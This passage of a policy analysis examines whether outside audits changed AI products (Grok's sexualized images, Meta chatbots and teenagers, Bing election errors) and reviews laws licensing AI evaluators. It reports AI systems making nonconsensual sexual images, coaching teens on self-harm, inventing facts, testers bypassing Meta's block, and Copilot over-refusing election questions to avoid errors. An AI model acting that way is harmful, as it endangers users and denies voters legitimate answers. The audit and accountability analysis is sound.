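| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14–15 | California opens an investigation; X announces measures against intimate images |
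| 22 | The Center for Countering Digital Hate publishes its estimate |

The last and most famous figure came from the Center, which estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million from December 29 to January 9. The Center published its estimate after both restrictions, so the estimate cannot have caused either of them unless the Center gave X the findings much earlier.

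AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, has a better claim to having changed what a developer did. Its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out four days before the first restriction on Grok. The report covered more than 20,000 images, of which 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) included a count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day.

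But pressure from regulators explains the timing at least as well. According to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, a law firm's summary, Ofcom gave X until January 9 to respond, and X put the tool behind its paywall that day. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the paywall as a response to bans and investigations. By AI Forensics' timeline, the two bans came after the paywall, so they could have contributed only to the second restriction. X has not publicly credited any of the researchers. AI Forensics may have strengthened the regulators' case, but France had opened its investigation before the group published anything.

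AI Forensics checked whether the change was real, whoever caused it. Its policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that images of people in minimal attire fell from about half of Grok's output on X to less than 10 percent by January 13 and 14. The number of such images probably fell even more sharply than their share, because verified users had made only 22 percent of all images before the paywall and made nearly all of them afterward. If those users kept making images at the same rate, and the share in minimal attire fell from 50 to 10 percent, the number of such images would have fallen by about 96 percent.

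Not all of Grok improved. AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualized images on January 20, and that Grok's own website had produced far more explicit material than its account on X. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters reporters also tried the chatbot after the restrictions. The public account had improved, but the chatbot still made sexualized pictures after the reporters warned that the subjects would be humiliated. On January 15, Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

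State attorneys general reached a similar view. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation of Nonconsensual*, they accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume of nonconsensual images, but demanded assurances that the safeguards would last. A company that fixes the public part of a product removes the images that researchers can most easily count. A retest should therefore cover every way of reaching the model, not only the one that caused the scandal.

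### From an estimate to a lawsuit

The Center's count came too late to influence X in January, but Baltimore later used it in a lawsuit against Musk's companies. The city sued on March 24 under its consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, 2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the complaint used the estimate of 3 million images over 11 days and accused the companies of promoting Grok as safe for everyday use.

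Oregon and Virginia followed on November 23 with separate but coordinated suits. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that both states relied on the Center's research, which estimated the scale of the problem and showed that almost 30 percent of the images of children were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them. The states want injunctions, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits.

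The research matters to these cases because the states are suing over what the companies told the public. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Oregon's complaint accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent the abuse. The companies had said they had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. A few illegal images would not make that statement false, because a company can miss something it does not tolerate, but leaving such images up for a week after a warning is much harder to reconcile with it.

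In court, the companies' lawyers can examine the count more closely than most readers would. The estimate of 23,000 images out of 4.6 million corresponds to about 100 images in the sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. The finding that almost 30 percent remained online is based on about 30 images. The total of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 30,000, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sexualized". The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated at least 1.8 million, or 41 percent of posts, but counted only images of women. The Center's estimate of 65 percent included men and children and came from a statistical model.

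The Center's research can still help the states. Even the lower estimate is very large, and an outside estimate can persuade officials to sue and help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss. After that, a state can usually demand the company's own records, which would show how many images Grok made and how staff responded to complaints. Those records may then replace the estimate as evidence. The Record gives the period as eight days and misnames the Center, and a defendant could use even small mistakes like these to discredit a complaint that contained them.

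Oregon had sued OpenAI six days earlier. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, writes that "multiple studies" show ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages and writing suicide notes. The announcement doesn't name the studies, but the Center reported such notes in both *Fake Friend* and *Safety Not Found*. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state is seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion.

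No one has yet shown that these suits changed either product. Oregon and Virginia allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images and "even advises users how to circumvent" its limits. If so, part of January's repair was never complete or did not last.

In October 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race, even from housing advertisements. Facebook promised to stop this and announced new checks in February 2017. That November, ProPublica bought dozens of housing advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans and Jews, and Facebook approved them, most within minutes. Without this follow-up, Facebook's changes would have appeared to work.

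Civil rights groups then sued. In a settlement in March 2019, Facebook agreed that advertisers for housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, gender or postal code. The federal government brought its own case, which ended in a 2022 settlement covering the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisements. The consulting firm Guidehouse acted as that settlement's independent reviewer, according to *AI auditing*, a review by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) of who audits AI and with what effect. After the publicity, Facebook had made a promise that failed its first retest. The lawsuits led to written duties and someone to check them, almost six years after the first article.

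### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta dismissed the testing as manufactured, but it stopped those accounts from using its main chatbot for sexual role-play after the *Journal* shared its findings. The *Journal* deserves credit for the change, but it then found that testers could often get past the new barrier by asking the chatbot to go back to the earlier scene.

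Officials in 28 states, including Virginia, soon demanded answers from Meta about reports of sexually explicit content reaching children, according to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Miyares Urges Meta to Protect Children from AI Exploitation Risks*. On August 14, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Reuters clearly influenced Meta, but it did so with a leaked document that outside testing could not have produced.

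Two weeks later, on August 28, *The Washington Post* published Common Sense Media's finding that Meta AI had coached teenage test accounts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Geoffrey Fowler, who wrote the article, later joined the Youth AI Safety Institute. On August 29, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss those three subjects or hold romantic conversations with teenagers, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use.

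Reuters and the states had concentrated on sexual and romantic talk, so they do not explain why Meta also mentioned eating disorders. That mention closely matches Common Sense Media's tests. But on August 26 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, which gave every chatbot company reason to think about self-harm that week. A US senator had also opened an inquiry, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies. Common Sense Media probably affected which subjects Meta listed, and perhaps when it announced them, but Meta would probably have acted even without the tests.

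Meta's announcement also described training that was still under way, so it showed an intention rather than a result. In January 2026, Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. It announced this shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. Meta was under so many pressures that no single group can reasonably claim credit for the suspension.

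### Microsoft and the elections

Microsoft promised to improve its chatbot after an audit by AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, but the improvement did not follow. In autumn 2023, the two organizations asked the chatbot, then called Bing Chat, about elections in Switzerland and in the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented scandals. It also often avoided the question.

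The groups published early results in October, and Microsoft said it would address the problems. A month later, the groups took another sample and found that Microsoft had corrected some individual answers, but the chatbot was still making the same kinds of mistake.

In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, began refusing many questions about elections. The original audit may have contributed, but in the meantime the European Commission had demanded information from Microsoft about the risks its AI features posed to elections, and Google had restricted its own chatbot. AI Forensics also tested the refusals and found that they depended heavily on the language of the question, so a voter could get a refusal in one language and a possibly wrong answer in another.

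Even consistent refusal would have solved only part of the problem. A chatbot that refused every election question would not invent scandals, but it would also fail to tell voters when the polls close. If an audit reports only errors, a company can easily improve its score by making its chatbot refuse more questions, so auditors should also count the questions that deserved an answer and did not get one.

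### Why most audits change little

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic AI audits from conferences held between 2018 and 2022, and examined examples of auditing by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms and consultants. They conclude that only some audits lead to the results the auditors want, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule.

Part of their explanation is that academic auditors often don't ask for changes. Researchers have to publish, and a paper can succeed whether or not the company reads it. Among audits of particular products, models and algorithms, 32.5 percent of abstracts contained some form of the word "bias" and 14 percent contained "accountability." Word counts are a rough measure of intentions, but these fit the review's other observation that academics rarely present their findings with demands for concrete change.

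Many prominent papers also came from collaborations with large technology companies, often about those companies' own systems. Such partnerships can lead to reforms inside a company, but seldom to calls for it to change its business. Audits by consultants and law firms working for the audited company are even harder to assess. The client usually keeps their reports confidential, so the public has little way to tell whether an audit changed anything.

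The academic audits with the most visible effects publicly named a company and then reached reporters, activists or regulators. The review credits civil society groups outside universities with winning lawsuits and getting governments to pause or abandon systems. One of its examples is Foxglove, a British nonprofit that takes legal action over technology. Unlike most testers, Foxglove had a client who could sue. It supported a challenge to an algorithm that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications, and the Home Office stopped using the algorithm in August 2020, before a court had ruled.

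A public audit without a lawsuit can also work if the owner can easily give up what the audit criticizes. Birhane had earlier helped audit 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image-recognition programs, and found racist and sexist labels in it. MIT withdrew the collection and acknowledged the audit. MIT gave up far less by withdrawing an old dataset than Meta or X would by withdrawing a popular chatbot feature.

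The review cannot show how often any kind of audit succeeds. It used selected examples from outside universities instead of a random sample, and it deliberately counted many sorts of impact, including media coverage. Lawsuits and moratoriums are also easier to see than unannounced improvements to a product. Its comparison is therefore better evidence of the routes audits can take than of which auditors do best.

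*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 cases in which organizations abandoned an algorithm because of its harms, and divides the process into discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death". An audit covers at most the first two or three stages. Someone then has to keep talking to the organization, often for years, and somebody with the power to end the system has to decide to do so. Because the study covers only systems that organizations abandoned, it doesn't show how many similar efforts failed.

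This suggests that a group should save part of its testing budget for a retest. Suppose it can afford 2,000 prompts. If it uses 1,000 to establish a failure and saves 1,000 for the retest, its first estimate will have a margin of error about 40 percent wider than if it had used them all at once. That loss of precision is modest, and worth accepting to learn whether the company kept its promise.

The four conditions may give auditors too little credit. A company may fix a fault without telling anyone, or test more carefully before a launch because it expects outsiders to look. Buyers of Amazon's software may have asked harder questions after 2018, even if Amazon never said so. These effects are real and could be larger than the visible ones. But if groups could take credit for effects no one can observe, they could claim almost anything, so it is better to call this influence unknown than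 to assume it.

| Audit and change | Change came after? | Company or document makes the link? | Retest | Main rival causes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades*: more accurate software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Yes | Yes, for IBM and Microsoft | Large improvement | Work already under way | Credited |
| Twitter users: end of automatic cropping for most previews | Yes | Yes | Visible to every user | Few | Credited to the users |
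| PIRG: FoloToy's sales pause and OpenAI's suspension of its access | Yes | Yes | None by FoloToy's critics before sales resumed | Few | Credited for the pause, not for a lasting repair |
| AI Forensics: X's limits on Grok | Yes | No | Large improvement on X, not in the separate app | Regulators, other researchers, press | Possible contributor |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate: X's limits on Grok | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not credited; states later used the count in lawsuits |
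| *Wall Street Journal*: Meta's block on sexual role-play | Yes | Yes | Easy to get around | Few | Credited for a weak repair |
| Common Sense Media: Meta's August 2025 rules for teenagers | Yes | Only by subject and timing | Announcement alone is not enough | Reuters, states, a senator, the Raine lawsuit | Probable contributor |
| AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch: Microsoft's promised corrections | Promise came after | Yes | Little change after a month | Not applicable | No lasting effect shown |
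| ProPublica: Facebook's limits on targeted housing advertisements | Yes | Yes, in later settlements | First repair failed | Lawsuits and federal action | Credited jointly with the groups that sued |

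## Authority granted by law

Many audits changed a product only after a court, a regulator or an attorney general took up the findings. Civil society groups do not have those powers, but the law can still give them a role in one of three ways. It can permit a group to test systems and publish the results without punishment. It can give a group an official designation, so that its verdict counts for some legal purpose. Or it can require a regulator to consider and answer a group's complaint.

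A group can have any of these without the others. A blogger who tests a chatbot usually has only permission. A designated auditor may get no reply when it writes to a regulator, and a charity with a right to complain may never have run a test. The US state laws of 2026 mostly concern designation, while British and EU law gives civil society more power to demand a response.

### Four state laws

| Law | Who may qualify | What independence means | Which risks count |
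|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | People, firms, universities and nonprofits that audit for someone else | No control by the company; fees allowed if they don't depend on the result | Any that the auditor can show it is able to assess |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors that register and pay a fee | No interest likely to impair judgment, no auditing one's own work, no job talks during the audit | Whatever state law requires companies to control |
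| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five outside bodies | Each applicant's own policies, subject to state approval | Injury, property damage, privacy harms and others the applicant proposes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Bodies with experience of frontier safety, chosen by the developer | No financial interest on either side; pay that doesn't depend on the result | Catastrophic risks |

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognized standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

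SB 813 explicitly includes nonprofits and sets no minimum size, but it defines an auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party". Common Sense Media would not fit that definition when it rates a chatbot on its own initiative, though it might if a school district commissioned the audit. Civil society also has no guaranteed place in the working groups that will help identify standards. Those groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency need only consult civil society "as appropriate".

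An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish safety standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the state decides who is a competent auditor but does not have to decide how safe a chatbot should be.

Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A general rating of how a chatbot talks to teenagers should fall outside that definition.

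The boundary is less clear when a nonprofit tests something that state law requires. For example, a 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and testing that protocol might seem to be a covered audit. A group testing on its own behalf should be safe from the ban, because AB 1405 defines an auditor as someone acting for a third party and the US Constitution protects published criticism. But the ban applies to any "person", so the agency ought to remove the doubt in its regulations.

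The registration fee could exclude small groups that want to conduct covered audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If 100 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of administration but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the agency could charge small nonprofits much less.

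AB 1405 has some good rules on conflicts of interest. It bars individual auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, which would cover the pending job offers that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, leaves out. But legislators dropped an earlier rule that would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking such a job. The law also requires auditors to give their report to the company, not to the public.

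### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 on June 2, 2026, according to Covington's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers can choose whether to have their models verified.

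Supporters and the legislature's researchers differ in how they describe who sets the safety standards. In a statement from Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, the law professor Gillian Hadfield says that "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts check them. According to the Office of Legislative Research, each applicant proposes the harms it will cover, the acceptable level of risk, and the measurements and targets it will use. The state can reject an application but does not write the standard.

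This could suit a small nonprofit with a specialty. A group with expertise in eating disorders could propose to verify only how chatbots handle that subject. It would still need to monitor the models it had verified and reassess them after important changes. It would also compete with other IVOs for customers, and a developer could pick the one with the easiest targets.

An advocacy group should also consider that companies could use its approval in court. If a chatbot injures someone and the victim sues, the company can show the court its verification, provided the injury is of a kind the IVO was approved to assess. A company could therefore use a children's charity's certificate against a child's family. The company cannot use the certificate if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction, or if the state brings the case.

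### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier developers, unlike the laws in California and New York. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the company has published an adequate safety framework, followed it, and met the law's other requirements for managing risk.

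The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have no such right. Under the Act, a company can still require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking, and it publishes the report with any redactions it can justify. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue.

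METR could probably qualify as an auditor, since the law requires experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. Most advocacy groups could not, and any group that did qualify would still need a developer to choose it. The law does not define the "financial interest" that disqualifies an auditor, so it is unclear whether a grant from an AI company, like those the Youth AI Safety Institute receives, would count.

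The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of what advocacy groups test. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to 500 suicidal teenagers in separate conversations, the harm would not qualify, even if many of them died.

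In Illinois, members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Officials must review reports from developers, but the law provides only that they "may" review reports from the public, so a nonprofit that reports an incident has no right to a response.

Other states have been more cautious. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury, Schwartz and Waters, reports that Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs and that Ohio has a bill to create voluntary licensing for them.

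### The federal bills

Congress had passed none of its main proposals for auditing advanced AI by early December 2026. The first was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would have licensed IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year, protected them from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, and overridden some state AI laws.

Sponsors turned part of that draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the act's aim as uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The July version would have required the largest developers to have a licensed IVO assess them every six months.

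Two more proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act had appeared by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still add rules for everyday harms if one passed.

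The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. This deadline is a year before the first audits under Illinois law can begin.

### The right to an answer in Britain and the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act lets qualifying groups send "super-complaints" to Ofcom. A group must represent users or the public and show that it is independent of the companies Ofcom regulates. It can complain that a service's features or a company's conduct creates a material risk of significant harm. A complaint about a single company must also be especially important or affect an especially large number of people. Ofcom must publish a response within a time limit, though it does not have to agree.

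Under an older British scheme, the consumer group Which? made a super-complaint in 2016 about fraudsters who trick people into sending them money by bank transfer. The payments regulator declined to make banks repay victims at the time, but its investigation helped lead to a voluntary code in 2019 and compulsory repayment in most cases from 2024. Which? could not decide the outcome, but the regulator had to give public reasons that Which? could then challenge.

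Online super-complaints became available at the end of 2025, and none against an AI product appears to be public yet. The Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, covers only some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share what they generate with each other. It covers Grok on X but may not cover a companion app that only talks privately with its user.

Nonprofits have already used Article 80 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against AI products. The article lets people authorize a qualifying nonprofit to complain to a data protection authority on their behalf. If the authority does nothing for three months, they can go to court. Member states may also let nonprofits act without anyone's authorization.

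In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely described him as having murdered two of his children. The complaint alleged a breach of the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The year before, noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries against Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. Meta paused the plan within days at the Irish regulator's request but went ahead in 2025. The complaints probably helped delay the training, although regulators had concerns of their own.

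A great advantage of Article 80 is that the nonprofit speaks for an identifiable person who has agreed to be represented. But the article covers only misuse of personal data. A chatbot that fails to give a suicidal teenager a hotline number may be dangerous without breaking data protection law.

The EU's AI Act gives civil society a small role in testing. Companies will assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring and education. Outside assessors called notified bodies will check some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. A nonprofit could become a notified body if it had the staff, independence and liability insurance, but established testing firms can meet those conditions more easily. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a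 reply.

### Should evaluators need a license?

The argument for licensing runs as follows:

1. Most people who rely on an audit cannot tell whether the auditor is competent and independent.
2. An incompetent or captured auditor can make a dangerous product look safe.
3. A licensing body can check auditors before anyone relies on them.
4. Auditors should therefore need a license.

Fathom is one of the main supporters of this view, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the bill's source. Fathom interviewed people in the industry and found that companies choose evaluators mostly by reputation and personal contacts. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that accreditors need to oversee auditors so that everyone follows the same rules. Fathom compares the result it wants to the safety mark on a toaster, which people trust without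 knowing who tested the toaster.

The first two premises are well supported, but the third is doubtful for now. Kalkar and colleagues, who favor designating IVOs, acknowledge that there are no established criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators yet. A licensing body can check staff qualifications and declared conflicts, but it has no accepted test of whether an auditor can find a dangerous fault. An evaluation of a chatbot may also go out of date sooner than one of a toaster, because a company can update the chatbot overnight.

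Official approval has not always ensured accurate assessments. American regulators had recognized the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008. In Gujarat, certified auditors still reported false readings for the factories that paid them. Licensing auditors is therefore no substitute for changing who selects and pays them. Pooled funding would make that change, but none of the four state laws requires it.

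Critics of licensing worry most about cost and political control. Large firms can spread fees, insurance and paperwork over many clients, but a group that tests one product a year cannot. AB 1405 also deems licensed accounting firms to meet many of its requirements if they follow their own profession's rules, an advantage a group of nurses or tenants would not have. Kalkar and colleagues suggest scaling requirements to an IVO's size, so that a small one could submit detailed protocols instead of employing a compliance team. They would also designate evaluators for particular kinds of work and let small specialists join a consortium.

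Political control is harder to guard against. Connecticut can withdraw its approval of an IVO if the IVO's participation "would not be in the public interest", a standard broad enough to cover an embarrassing finding. The federal government's attempt to deport the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows that officials sometimes target critics of technology companies. A licensing law should therefore list specific grounds for withdrawing approval, give the evaluator a hearing and allow a court appeal.

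A third worry is that licensed evaluators will test only for the disasters named in the law. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation should depend on how people use a system. The same model might need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They want lawmakers to decide which uses need evaluation, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are. They also want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

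The proposal would cover many more of the harms that civil society groups care about, and it would create more work for evaluators like its authors' own organizations. It would cost much more than auditing a few frontier developers. The most sensible place to start is probably uses where people have little choice, such as hiring, welfare and schools.

Even this broader system would suit evaluation nonprofits better than advocacy groups, because Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to begin without a preferred finding. A group that had spent a year campaigning against a chatbot would struggle to meet that condition, and it might not want to give up its campaign to get a license.

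Courts and customers may rely on a certificate that a company has met a legal standard, so the argument for licensing justifies restricting who can issue one, but not who can test a product and publish the results. For an advocacy group, a right to a response from officials would usually be more useful than a license. Illinois could require its officials to respond within 90 days to well-documented reports from qualified groups, and could extend the scope of those reports to everyday harms. Officials would need a way to reject weak complaints, as Ofcom does, but rejected groups could still publish their findings.
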